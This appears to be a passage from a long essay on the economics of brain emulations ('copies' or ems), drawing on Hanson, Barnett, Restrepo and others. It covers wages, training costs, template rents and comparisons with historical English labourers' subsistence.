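This result depends on Hanson's assumption that interest rates stay constant. He says wages fall with computer prices "unless interest rates rise very rapidly". Rates might rise that fast if nothing were scarce, so that doubling every input doubled output. The return on factories and other capital would then have to climb as machine workers became cheaper. Anyone financing a computer would want the same return, so computers would cost more to rent and pay would fall more slowly than computer prices. Copies would be no better off, since they would still pay what they earned to whoever financed their hardware.

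In one version of Hanson's model, customers insist on humans for some services, perhaps for the status of being served by a real person, and human labour might keep a weight of 0.05. Human wages then rise with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In another, jobs differ in how well machines can do them, so computers take them over one by one, and human wages can rise for a long time before they fall. On his example figures, machines might go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three-quarters in four years.

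Hanson also lets technology improve with experience, so that producing more makes the economy more productive. Cutting the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit, with no fixed factor to hold it back. But a change of 0.01 in one weight has such a large effect that these figures are better evidence about the equations than about any real economy. Hanson bases his conclusions on the version where technology improves at a steady rate.

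As in his 1994 essay, people who own assets do well. If humans keep a constant share of the world's capital, their income grows with output even as wages collapse.

### What could play the part of land

The fixed factor in an economy can change, as it did in England when coal made land less important. Whatever first holds down the pay of copies might also be temporary.

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett suggests that the scarce input would change over time, and that in the short run it could be ordinary capital such as factories, roads and railways. He is writing about human wages after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, by which he means technology that can replace human workers in every task, but the same reasoning applies to copies. The number of artificial workers can grow as fast as the hardware that runs them, and the world's computing power doubles every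 few years, but doubling the American railway network would take far longer, partly because of planning and permits.

Suppose labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, capital 0.3 and land 0.1. If the number of workers rises a hundredfold while capital and land stay the same, wages fall to about 16 per cent of their old level. If capital instead grows fast enough to keep its return steady, wages fall by only 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14, per cent for each 1 per cent increase in workers, and it would take nearly 400,000 times as many workers to lower wages that far. A shortage of factories and railways could therefore cut wages sharply, but only until someone built more, which copies could help do.

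To analyze long-run wages, Barnett imagines a second Earth with the same people, machines and land as ours. The two Earths together would produce exactly twice as much as one, and wages would not change. Wages fall only if some essential input cannot double along with the rest. He thinks land and energy are such inputs, because investment cannot create more of them.

Trading with a new country that had its own fields and factories, like the second Earth, would probably make most people richer. A million new copies would bring skills but no land or factories, so they would have to use the existing ones.

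Better technology could still offset the effect of crowding on pay, and Barnett expects this to happen for many years. More workers, human or artificial, do more research. Suppose that 1 per cent more copies, some of them scientists, eventually makes the economy 0.3 per cent more productive. With a wage slope of 0.5, pay would fall by 0.2 per cent instead of 0.5. If productivity rose by 0.6 per cent, pay would rise as copies multiplied. With the slope of 0.14 from the example above, any productivity gain over 0.14 per cent would raise pay.

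Barnett replies that this cannot continue forever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows, land and energy matter again, and adding workers lowers wages even if capital grows with them. Wages would then fall towards the energy cost of the cheapest worker, which could be well below the cost of feeding a human. He guesses a one in three chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence by 2045, and two in three by 2125. He does not derive these figures from the model, and they reflect his hope that technology will hold wages up for a while.

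In his most extreme example, computers fill so much of the solar system's land that food becomes unaffordable on a human wage. This could happen before land ran out, because a family could not afford the rent on a field that could instead hold computers earning a thousand times as much as the family did. But computers can run in deserts or at sea, where nobody grows food, so they would have to be extraordinarily numerous before they competed for farmland everywhere.

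Machines are capital, and for two centuries more capital has raised wages because each new machine still needed people somewhere. The power loom replaced hand weavers, but someone had to mind it, and cheap cloth left people with money to spend on things that other workers made. A copy that could mind the loom, repair it and do whatever job came next would not need people, whether economists call it capital or labour. The historical pattern still applies to any period in which copies can do only some jobs, which is when Hanson's model also has human wages rising.

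Another common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it sets no lower limit on wages, so humans might always find something to sell but earn too little to live on. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, said in a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that they might find nothing to sell if the work around them moved too fast. If a person does one-tenth of a job more slowly or less reliably than machines do the rest, she can spoil the whole product, and an employer might not want her at any wage.

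### The case that only hardware is scarce

Restrepo disagrees with Barnett about what would limit the economy. In his model, either people or computers can do any kind of work, and computers need a certain amount of computing power for each kind. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. He suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. As computing power grows, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. From then on, total output grows at the same rate as computing power, and no fixed resource limits it as land does in the Malthusian model.

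Wages in this economy do not fall towards zero. A worker earns at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace her, and that value settles at a constant level. Restrepo also argues that total human wages could not be lower than they were before the machines arrived. If one worker in a thousand moved to a region without such machines and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the new economy, the move would raise total output, which cannot happen if a competitive economy is already using everyone in the best way.

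He acknowledges that this reasoning fails if the economy relies on other finite resources. The people in the separate region would have to outbid the machines for fields and fuel. He thinks the damage would be limited because artificial workers would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, though workers who own no land might not benefit.

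Restrepo writes about humans, but his model implies that a copy's pay equals the value of the computing power it uses, which is also what the owner of that computing power can charge. The copy would keep nothing, even though the economy would grow forever and human wages would never collapse. This is the earlier example with α at zero. Almost all income would go to the owners of computing power, and labour's share would shrink towards zero.

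This picture requires computing power to grow without limit, and Restrepo assumes that it will, without explaining who builds the machines or why. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform at most 10^21 operations a second, along with estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 and that the eventual limit on computing might be 10^54. The world's capacity must be well above the 2023 figure today, but by that figure all the world's computers could then have run between a thousand and a hundred thousand minds that each needed as much computing power as a brain. If copyable minds had appeared that year, the shortage of machines would have been severe.

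The speculative upper limit of 10^54 is 10^33 times the 2023 figure. But an economy that doubled its computing power every year would reach the limit in about 110 years, and one that doubled it every month would take a little over nine years. Restrepo's economy could therefore last a long time compared with a human career, though that may be a short time for copies. After that, Barnett's fixed resources would start to push pay down.

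### Running out of uses for more copies

Pay could also fall if customers had enough of what copies produced. If clients needed only so many contracts, adding lawyers would lower the value of each lawyer's work even with unlimited land and machines. Trammell told Patel that the usual description of computing power as getting cheaper every 18 months could also be put as its value halving, because people are running out of uses for it so fast.

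New uses can reverse this. Patel said that the H100, a chip that many AI companies use, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although newer and better chips are available. He attributed this to better AI models, which have made an hour of computing worth more. The rise might also reflect a temporary shortage of chips, and one rental price is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

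Trammell expects machine-made goods to keep attracting most spending because people keep inventing new things to buy, though he said it could go either way. He imagined someone in medieval Mongolia, who knew only horses, yogurt and tents, trying to predict what people would buy once machines did most of the work. That person might have expected people to get enough of all three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other goods, and the share of spending that goes to singers has stayed tiny. If Trammell is right, a lack of demand would hold down the pay of copies in particular trades but not across a whole economy.

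Human attention might become scarce instead. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks people will pay extra for some services because a human provides them. The number of humans grows slowly, so human time could be the fixed factor, and humans would collect the rent. This would help the people who sold such services, as in Hanson's variation with a few jobs reserved for humans, but not copies, unless customers accepted them as human.

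One of Imas's experiments suggests that being human might not be enough to keep a worker's pay high if the worker has many duplicates. He and his colleagues found that people would pay much more for a unique art print by a human artist than for one made by AI. When told there would be 500 copies of the human-made print, people offered much less for it, but the number of copies made no difference to what they would pay for the AI print. The experiment tested pictures, not minds, so it is only a hint. Still, clients who want a particular therapist might value her less if a million copies of her were available.

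Spending also depends on who has the money. Trammell argued that if some people never tire of accumulating capital, they will save more than everyone else and eventually own most of the wealth. In the past, heirs squandered such fortunes or foundations gave them away, but he thought this might happen less if owners lived much longer. Imas expected the returns on capital to fall as it accumulated, and he doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake, since most want to spend it or gain admiration. Trammell answered that a few exceptions already exist.

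A few owners who wanted as many machines as possible might be enough to keep demand for copies growing. They would keep building after everyone else had all the contracts, robots and entertainment they could use, and copies would find work on those machines. Only a shortage of something nobody could manufacture, such as land or energy, would then stop them.

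## What changes when copies inherit skills

The copies competing for machines in the earlier examples all did the same work equally well. Farming societies had skilled and unskilled workers, and a craftsman earned more than a labourer partly because somebody had paid to train him. Whether a copy's skill would earn it more than its running cost depends on how many others have the same skill and who controls the template it was copied from.

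### What a trained worker used to cost

A chimpanzee can feed itself by the age of five, according to *The importance of elders*. Human children take much longer. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, a simulation study, describes an influential model of foraging societies in which each child needs food from others for up to 20 years. More recent evidence suggests that people become good hunters earlier than the model assumed. Even so, *Reproduction and production in a social context* reports that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, parents and children together eat more than they produce until the parents are 40 on average.

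English children often started earning young. *Children's work and Wages, 1270-1860* (Horrell and Humphries, 2018) collects 3,814 records of children's work and pay. Parish officials put some children to work spinning and knitting at six. The pay was usually small. In 1300–01 an abbey's farm paid a boy four pence and six baskets of grain to help its shepherds through twelve weeks of lambing. The records cover only waged work, so they leave out children who worked for their parents.

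Learning a craft took several more years. According to the economist Carolyn Tuttle, apprentices lived with a master and received training instead of wages, and most could set up on their own by the age of 21. Many families also paid the master a fee, called a premium. Apprenticeship was the main way people in pre-industrial England learned a trade. Minns and Wallis note in *Why did (pre-industrial) firms train?* (2011) that many apprentices never finished. A master could feed and train a beginner, then lose him just as he became useful. In *The price of human capital in a pre-industrial economy* (2013), Minns and Wallis found that premiums partly compensated masters for this risk and also varied with the scarcity rents a trade offered.

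A town that wanted ten more blacksmiths had to raise ten children and train each of them.

### Fewer children, better taught

Because every child needs its own food and schooling, parents have to choose between having many children and teaching a few well. Some economists think this choice explains how societies escaped the Malthusian condition. Oded Galor and David Weil published the best-known version in 2000, in *Population, Technology, and Growth*.

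In their model, a parent divides her time between work and children. If she gives a share s of it to children, and each child takes a share q to raise and a further share e to educate, the number of children she can have is:

n = s / (q + e)

Suppose raising a child takes a tenth of a parent's time and educating it takes another tenth. A parent who gives a fifth of her time to children can have two uneducated children or one educated child. She cares about her children's total earning power, so she chooses the educated child if education more than doubles what a child can earn. Each child in the model has one parent, so the population would double every generation if every parent had two children and hold steady if every parent had one.

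In Galor and Weil's argument, education adds little in a poor economy where technology hardly changes, and parents who become richer have more children, as Malthus expected. But a larger population produces more new ideas, so technology gradually changes faster. Education becomes more valuable because it helps people cope with unfamiliar techniques. Parents start to educate their children, which speeds up invention further, and eventually they have fewer children. Population growth then slows while productivity keeps rising, so wages can rise permanently.

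Horrell and Humphries point out that economists still disagree about what made parents switch. Their records could help, because a child who earns money is cheaper to raise. They found that children's pay responded to population trends, but also to regional growth and to which industries were expanding. A later version, *Children's work and wages in Britain, 1280-1860* (Humphries and Horrell, 2019), covers 3,873 children and finds that children's real wages rose after the Black Death.

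Copying removes the choice between number and training that the theory depends on, because a copy family has to pay for training only once. Suppose training a contract lawyer costs 1 million dollars and stays useful for ten years, which is about 274 dollars a day, ignoring interest. Suppose also that machines are plentiful and rent for 5 dollars a day. A family with 1 million dollars a day to spend could run 200,000 untrained copies. If it had to train every copy separately, as parents educate every child, it could afford fewer than 3,600. Because it trains only one, it can run about 199,945 trained copies, 55 fewer than if none were trained.

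Faster invention would make little difference. If the training went out of date after one year instead of ten, the family would have about 550 fewer copies out of 200,000. Parents in Galor and Weil's model respond to rapid change by having fewer children, but a copy family would have almost no reason to make fewer copies. Wages could still rise if productivity grew faster than factories could build machines, but copyable minds would no longer escape the Malthusian trap by having smaller families.

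### Hanson's three-part wage

Hanson told io9 that once people can make hardware quickly, the wage in each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs. One is the cost of renting and running the hardware. Another is the cost of training for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. The third is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. As a daily wage, this is:

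w = r + T / (N × D) + c

Here r is the daily cost of the hardware, T is the cost of training, N is the number of copies who share it, D is the number of days the training stays useful, and c is the extra payoff. The table leaves out c and uses the same figures as before.

| Copies sharing the training | Training cost per copy per day | Training plus a $5 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $274 | $279 |
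| 55 | $4.98 | $9.98 |
| 1,000 | 27 cents | $5.27 |
| 1 million | 0.03 cents | $5.00 |

Charging 5 per cent interest would raise the cost for a single copy to about 355 dollars a day, but the cost for a million copies would still be negligible.

A human lawyer is in the first row of the table. Nobody else can use her training, so her pay has to cover its full cost or people will stop training as lawyers. In a large trade, a copy's pay would have to cover almost none of the cost of its training. But if clients needed only 20 translators of some rare language, training would add about 14 dollars a day to the wage, nearly three times the cost of the machine. That money would go to whoever had paid for the training, so the copies would be no richer.

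The third cost, c, arises because training is risky. Suppose one family already has a trained lawyer and another is thinking of training one. If the two compete until the wage falls to 5 dollars, neither recovers its training costs. The second family will train a lawyer only if it expects the wage to stay above 5 dollars, or expects its own lawyer to be better. In a trade with a million jobs, this reluctance may not matter much. If the families split the work equally, each could recover its costs by charging about a twentieth of a cent per copy per day.

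Cheap copying would also make it worth spending more on training. Hanson expects ems to want workers who perform alike but trainees who vary widely, presumably because a family can train many, keep the best and copy that one. Training a hundred lawyers at 1 million dollars each would cost a family of a million copies less than 3 cents per copy per day. If the best lawyer did 1 per cent more work than the average one, the extra output would be worth 5 cents per copy per day.

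### Charging for a template

Skill might keep pay up if nobody else had the same template. A commenter on *Ems Like Alters?*, an Overcoming Bias post, compares templates to land. If templates were the input that limited production, the rent would go to whoever had the rights to them, so the commenter's descendants could live well if they owned the rights to their own mind. This is a good argument against treating subsistence as inevitable, but it holds only if the template has no close substitute.

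Software companies are in this position when they charge far more for a program than it costs to make another copy. If one family owned the only template for a trade and machines were plentiful at 5 dollars a day, the family would limit the number of copies, as the single machine company did in the earlier example. Pay would again settle at twice the cost of the machine, but this time the family would collect the extra 5 dollars. If it shared the money equally, its members could live well above their running cost.

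If the family had a rival, it could charge only for being better than that rival. In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated how much that advantage would be worth. Among 10 billion people whose ability follows a normal distribution, the best would on average be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the second-best about 0.15 behind. Using the spread of wages today, he calculated that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the second-best.

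On a machine that rents for 5 dollars a day, that lead is worth about 15 cents. A family of a million copies would collect 150,000 dollars a day and recover the cost of its training in a week, but each copy would hardly notice its share. Hanson calculates that the members could take 20 minutes more leisure a day than members of the second-best family.

He thinks this is an underestimate, partly because real abilities may have more extreme outliers than a normal distribution. The two best families might also agree not to undercut each other. He estimates that they could then take 30 and 10 extra minutes of leisure while still competing with the third-best. A commenter on the post argues that the best worker's lead over the median grows without limit as a job gets harder, because eventually the median worker cannot do it at all. Even if that is true, pay depends on the lead over the second-best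 worker, who may also be able to do the job.

A reviewer of Hanson's book asked whether partly restrained competition would leave wages 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence. Judging by these figures, wages in a large trade with two able rivals would probably be closer to 1 per cent above.

### Contracts within a copy family

Even a family with the best template would lose its premium if its members undercut each other. In comments on Overcoming Bias, replies that appear to be Hanson's describe a contract that would prevent this. The family pays for a member's training and marketing in return for a share of her wages, and she can make a copy to fill a new job only if the copy will pay that share too. The copy therefore can't accept a wage that only covers its running cost.

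Another commenter replies that a copy facing deletion has nothing to lose by breaking the contract. If one copy escaped, offered to work for less and copied itself, wages would fall to the cost of the hardware. The commenter doubts that copies would accept deletion out of loyalty to their family, or that the family would pay for machine time just to punish a traitor.

Hanson answers that families without enforceable contracts would go bankrupt because they could not recover their fixed costs. This explains why successful families would want such contracts, but not how they would enforce them. A runaway copy already has the training and no debt to repay, so it can profitably charge less than the family that paid for the training. English masters faced a similar problem with apprentices who left early, but they could ask parents for a premium in advance, whereas a new copy has no parents to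 pay one and usually no savings.

The family could protect itself better by owning the machines its copies run on and having clients pay it directly. A runaway would then have to find its own machine and clients. Some clients might prefer to deal with the family anyway, because it has a reputation to lose. But if the family controls a member's machine and pay, she depends on whoever runs the family much as she would on an employer, and she might never receive the premium.

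A commenter gives an example of how the interests of a family of copies could conflict with those of its members. If an important new technology appears, the cheapest response might be for one member to learn it, and for the family to then turn off everyone else and make new copies of that member. If every member had a vote and wanted to go on living, the family would probably reject this plan and lose work to a family that accepted it.

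### Stolen templates and cheap retraining

A thief could undercut a family for the same reason a runaway could. Families would have to protect a file that is also a clever mind and might want to escape.

How much a thief could earn depends on how much the family charges. If the family's lead over the next one is worth 15 cents per copy per day, a thief who also has to rent machines and find clients would make little from each stolen copy. A family that has the only template and charges 5 dollars above the cost of the machine would be a much better target. Theft would therefore reduce the highest premiums the most.

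Rivals could also train their own lawyers quickly. Hanson told io9 that running an em twice as fast would cost about twice as much in hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an em could go through ten years of training in less than four days. The hardware would cost about 18,000 dollars at any speed, which is ten years at 5 dollars a day. The rest of the million dollars would pay for teachers, tools and failed attempts, and the teachers would be cheap if they were copies too.

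A trade that depended on slow human colleagues or physical practice would take longer to learn. But where ems could learn everything from other ems, a family might keep a new skill to itself for only days. Its lasting advantage would be natural talent, which training cannot supply.

Cheap retraining might not help the copies already at work. Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might become less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. A family would then save younger versions of its members and train one of those whenever a trade changed. He forecast in 2008, and repeated on Overcoming Bias, that people would make millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained em and evict them when their training became obsolete. A craftsman with outdated skills could fall back on labouring, but a copy that cannot earn 5 dollars a day loses its machine.

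### Why a few templates could fill most jobs

The second-best lawyer in a city today can earn nearly as much as the best, because the best has only so many hours to sell. Copying the best lawyer removes that limit. If the best lawyer's copies earn only the 5 dollars needed to rent the machine each runs on, a lawyer who gets 3 per cent less done on the same machine can earn only about 4.85 dollars. That does not cover the rent, so she loses all her work.

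Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy families. He thinks they would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Each family would be well known enough to go by a single name, and the common families would discriminate against rarer ones. Newcomers would have to match the leaders' skill and overcome that prejudice.

The second-best lawyer would affect wages even if nobody hired her, because she limits what the best family can charge. If the best family raised its price by more than 3 per cent, clients could switch to her. Until then, her template could sit in storage at almost no cost. A third-best template in storage would discourage the top two from agreeing to raise their prices together.

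Clients would sometimes have good reason to want variety. If a million lawyers shared a blind spot, every contract they wrote could have the same flaw. A careful client might pay lawyers from a different family to check the work, even if they were slightly worse. Hanson expects work teams to combine members with different information sources and thinking styles, and people to copy whole teams together.

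Copies of the same person would also become different from each other. In 1994 Hanson wrote that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and suggested that an upload with a million copies might try especially hard to be different. But the copies would still have the same talents, so this seems a weaker source of variety than hiring from another family.

Variety would create jobs for more families without necessarily raising anyone's pay. If every team needed one cautious lawyer and one inventive one, the best of each type would have millions of copies, but would still face rivals of the same type. Pay would stay high only where one family could do something clients needed much better than anyone else.

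### Would employers choose the most docile minds?

Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". In his view, humans would initially decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies lived in. Most people would not regard ems as human, so morality and law would do little to protect them. Employers acting in their own interest would then choose people to copy above all for their docility, and later generations would be docile too, like farm animals. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

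He also thinks copying would remove the main selfish reason to treat workers well, which is that employers don't know what their workers can do. An employer could make a few dozen copies of an em, threaten to kill them if they failed, and see how much they achieved. The employer could then demand the same from every other copy and punish any that fell short. This would matter even for free workers, who are sometimes paid more than the minimum they would accept because their employer doesn't know what that minimum is.

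Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, says such a test would work only for fairly uniform tasks that stay the same for a long time. If a human owner checked once a day on an em running at a thousand times human speed, the em would experience nearly three years between checks. A test at the start of that period might be little help in predicting the em's work at the end. An em supervisor could check more often, but then the owner would have to know what to expect of the supervisor.

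Hanson thinks docility would be worth less than Caplan supposes. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he says personality researchers group docility with passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, which goes with lower productivity in most jobs, and more agreeable, which goes with higher productivity. He also argues that harsh control worked best for masters in simple work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton, while slaves whose work needed judgement or initiative often had more freedom and kept some of what they earned.

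He made a similar point in *Caplan on Age of Em*, another post on the site. He wrote that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by threats of pain. He accepted that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

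The two never settled how much of Hanson's book depends on this. Caplan said at least 90 per cent of its details do, according to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, his summary of the dispute, Hanson put the figure at 63 per cent from the same details and attributed half of that to Caplan's view that ems would be literally like robots.

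An employer saves little on wages by choosing obedience over skill if competition has pushed pay to within 3 per cent of the machine's rent. On a machine that rents for 5 dollars a day, a worker who demands nothing above the rent saves him at most 15 cents. If she gets 5 per cent less done than the best worker, he loses 25 cents. He would gain from choosing her only if her obedience also made her cheaper to supervise or less likely to run away. Caplan's argument is therefore stronger where a skilled family charges a high premium, since an obedient worker from another family could take the job for much less.

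Docility could also help a copy family keep its prices up. The contract that stops members from undercutting each other is hard to enforce because a desperate copy would break it. Obedient copies might keep to it even when the alternative was deletion, which would let the family charge as high a premium as competition allowed.

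## What subsistence meant for farm workers and would mean for copies

People who argue about whether copies would live "at subsistence" often mean different things by the word. In the Malthusian model, subsistence is the wage that holds a population steady. Historians who compare living standards usually mean the cost of the food, fuel and clothing that keep a family alive and fit to work. The Malthusian wage can be much higher than this cost. For example, David Ricardo thought an English labourer would consider his pay too low to support a family if it bought only potatoes and a mud cabin.

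### Counting baskets of goods

Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, recalls a mistake he made when he began teaching. To show students how poor people were before industrialisation, he gave them a handout with a budget based on that of a gardener in Ealing, near London, which Sir Frederick Eden had recorded in the 1790s. When an Indian development economist asked what the classical economists had meant by a subsistence wage, Allen showed him the handout. His colleague saw meat, cheese and beer in the budget and said that these people were very rich.

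Allen now thinks his colleague was right. If the gardener's family had replaced their bread, meat, beer, cheese and sugar with oatmeal, they could have eaten as many calories and saved about half their income. Most of the world's poor did live on the cheapest grain they could find. Allen therefore uses two baskets of goods, which both provide 2,100 calories a day. These are the amounts for one person for a year:

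| | Respectable basket | Bare-bones basket |
|---|---|---|
| Bread or grain | 182 kg of bread | 170 kg of oatmeal |
| Beans or peas | 34 kg | 20 kg |
| Meat | 26 kg | 5 kg |
| Butter or oil | 5.2 kg | 3 kg |
| Cheese | 5.2 kg | none |
| Eggs | 52 | none |
| Beer | 182 litres | none |
| Cloth | 5 metres | 3 metres |
| Soap | 2.6 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Candles | 2.6 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Lamp oil | 2.6 litres | 1.3 litres |
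| Fuel | about 1,470 kWh | about 590 kWh |

Allen measures a labourer's living standard by multiplying his daily wage by 250 working days and dividing the result by the cost of four baskets, for a man, a woman and two children, plus 5 per cent for rent. A ratio of 1 means that the man earns just enough to cover his family's baskets and rent.

Allen (2013) explains in *Poverty Lines in History, Theory, and Current International Practice* that an earlier, cheaper version of the basket allowed only 1,455 calories a head per day, about what the poorest tenth of Indians ate. A building labourer who spent his days digging and carrying wood needed about 3,160. Revising the basket made subsistence about 40 per cent more expensive, so eighteenth-century London labourers are now estimated to have earned about three times subsistence rather than four.

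On the newer basis, building labourers earned these multiples of the bare-bones standard:

| | 1700–60 | 1820 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 3 | 2.5 | at least 3 |
| Rest of southern England | 2 | 2.5 | at least 3 |
| Northern England | 1.5 | 2.5 | at least 3 |

In northern Italy, a labourer's earnings roughly equalled the cost of keeping a family at subsistence in the early eighteenth century, and were lower after 1760. Allen suggests that where earnings fell short of that cost, either the labourers were unmarried or their wives and children had to work.

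Some English workers did worse than the builders. A southern farm labourer could rarely keep a family at the respectable standard on his own pay. Between 1700 and 1775 his wife's spinning could raise the family about 20 per cent above that standard, but machines later destroyed her trade. Northern handloom weavers had fallen to a bare-bones living after 1830.

England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, so wages were above the Malthusian subsistence wage for much of that time. We can't tell how far above from the baskets, because they measure what people could buy, not births and deaths.

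### How many days a labourer worked

Allen's figures depend on the assumption that labourers worked 250 days a year. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) avoids this assumption by using 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year. Dividing a year's pay by the daily wage gives the number of days a casual labourer would have had to work to earn the same amount. That number was below 150 in parts of the medieval period and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

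This makes medieval labourers look poorer and later ones richer than daily wages suggest. After the Black Death, two or three days of casual work a week could match a yearly worker's pay. Labourers either preferred time off or could not find more work. An unskilled man's yearly income could buy more than two respectable baskets, enough for himself and a wife, only after about 1700. These baskets are for one person and follow an older design, so they are not directly comparable with the family ratios above. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, found that unskilled women did not share the "golden age" that followed the plague.

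One weakness of the yearly figures is that many of these workers received board and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf usually had to value at the price of one respectable basket. If cash made up a share s of a worker's pay, his income in baskets is therefore 1/(1 − s). Before the Black Death cash was less than a fifth of pay, which gives less than 1.25 baskets. By about 1850 it was 70 per cent, which gives 3.3. This calculation can never put a worker below one basket, however badly his employer fed him. The cash that some employers paid in place of board mostly matches the price of a respectable basket, but in the 1560s and 1570s it was closer to the price of the bare-bones basket.

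### Why an unhealthy country could pay better

Disease raises the subsistence wage in the Malthusian model, and better sanitation lowers it. If dirty water kills an extra five people in every thousand each year, population growth slows by 5 percentage points a decade. With a population response γ of 0.09, the subsistence wage then rises by about 74 per cent.

That figure should not be taken literally. With γ at 0.03, the lower of the English estimates, the same deaths would raise the subsistence wage more than fivefold, which is hard to believe. The calculation also leaves out the way disease weakens the people it doesn't kill.

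Economic historians have nevertheless used the idea to explain real differences in income. In his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*, Gregory Clark argued that poor hygiene helped to keep incomes in England and the Netherlands above those in China and Japan, where people were cleaner. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argued that the Black Death set off a lasting change in Europe. Survivors earned more and bought more goods made in towns, so the towns grew, and towns were deadly places to live. Rulers could tax their richer subjects to pay for wars, and both war and trade spread more disease. On this view, high death rates kept incomes high, and English labourers owed some of their beef and beer to the deaths of their neighbours.

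Higher pay could therefore come with a worse life. British men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born earlier, although average real wages were rising. Allen thinks disease in the growing cities may be one reason.

### Minds that do not fall ill

Copies would not get this grim benefit. Some would still be lost to faulty machines or sabotage, but people could replace them so quickly that pay would hardly change. If 1 per cent of copies were lost each month and γ were 1 a month, as in the earlier example, pay would need to be only about 1 per cent above the running cost to keep their numbers steady.

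A catastrophe would not help the surviving copies either. The Black Death raised wages because it killed labourers and left the land untouched. If a software fault erased half of all copies, the machines and templates would survive, and people could restart the missing workers by morning. If a fire destroyed half the machines instead, the remaining copies would each produce about 41 per cent more, assuming a wage slope of 0.5. But copies would compete for the remaining machines, and higher rents would absorb the gain.

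Copies have no childhood, disease or old age to pay for, so only the cost of the machine necessarily limits their numbers. Unless someone restricts copying, the two meanings of subsistence are therefore much closer for copies than they were for English labourers.

### What the running cost pays for

Hanson expects copies to spend about as much on renting hardware as on the energy and cooling it needs. If a machine costs 5 dollars a day in total, about 2.50 dollars would go to rent and 2.50 dollars to energy and cooling.

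Comfort could be very cheap for copies. Hanson expects that they would spend their leisure in virtual places of great beauty and would not need to suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or dirt. A virtual palace would cost little more than a bare room, but company would be expensive because every intelligent guest would also need a machine to run on.

Time off would also be expensive. A copy that works 12 hours a day, the figure Hanson suggests, has to pay for 24 hours of hardware, so each hour of work costs 42 cents. A copy that is started fresh, works without a break and is then ended costs 21 cents an hour. At 8 hours of work a day, the long-lived copy would cost three times as much per hour as the short-lived one. This is probably why Hanson thinks short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would cut costs by a factor of two or three and do most of the work. A medieval labourer who took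 half the year off gave up some income, but he had no equivalent of hardware rent to pay on those days.

Because the cost of running a copy is proportional to its speed, a copy with some savings could survive for a very long time by slowing down. Hanson thinks this would probably work down to at least a millionth of human speed. At a thousandth of human speed, a copy would cost half a cent a day, and 36.50 dollars invested at 5 per cent would pay for that indefinitely. But a century would feel to the copy like about five weeks. Hanson warns that slow copies would live only as long as the civilisation around them stayed stable.

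Slowing down would not help a copy that earned too little, because running at half speed would halve both the hardware it needed and the work it did.

### Which comforts would survive

Hanson's claim that selection eliminates "frills" amounts to saying that spending survives if it raises output by more than it costs. On a machine that costs 5 dollars a day, a pleasant view costing a tenth of a cent a day would need to make its owner only 0.02 per cent more productive. An hour off would need to raise productivity much more, since it would cost 21 cents.

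In a discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter who appears to be Hanson says that poor copies could have surroundings we would call luxurious. Another replies that this is true only if luxury doesn't distract them from work, because copies who cared about it would lose their jobs to copies who thought only about the job. The first commenter answers that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Both could be right, because selection might leave copies with luxurious surroundings but no wish to stop work and enjoy them.

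English labourers kept frills that a stricter market would have eliminated. Eden was astonished at how much good white bread the gardener's family ate, and he noted that a southern farmer who tried to feed his men on cheaper soups and puddings would have seemed very hard-hearted. Custom could keep labourers eating bread that cost more than twice as much per calorie as oatmeal, partly because farmers could not replace them with copies of a worker who liked oatmeal.

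### Copies that own property

A copy that earns 5 dollars a day and pays 5 dollars in rent cannot save. It also has little influence on what the economy produces, since it buys only computing power. A copy that owned its machine would be better off, but only because it had wealth, and owning railway shares would help it just as much.

Suppose a copy that costs 5 dollars a day to run wants an income of twice that. At 5 per cent interest, it needs 36,500 dollars in savings to earn the other 5 dollars a day. If its pay is 1 per cent above its running cost, it can save 5 cents a day and will have enough in about 95 years. Interest rates might be much higher in a fast-growing economy, which would shorten the wait. Competition leaves many firms earning little more than their costs, but a few earn more for a while, invest it and grow. Some copy families could be lucky in the same way.

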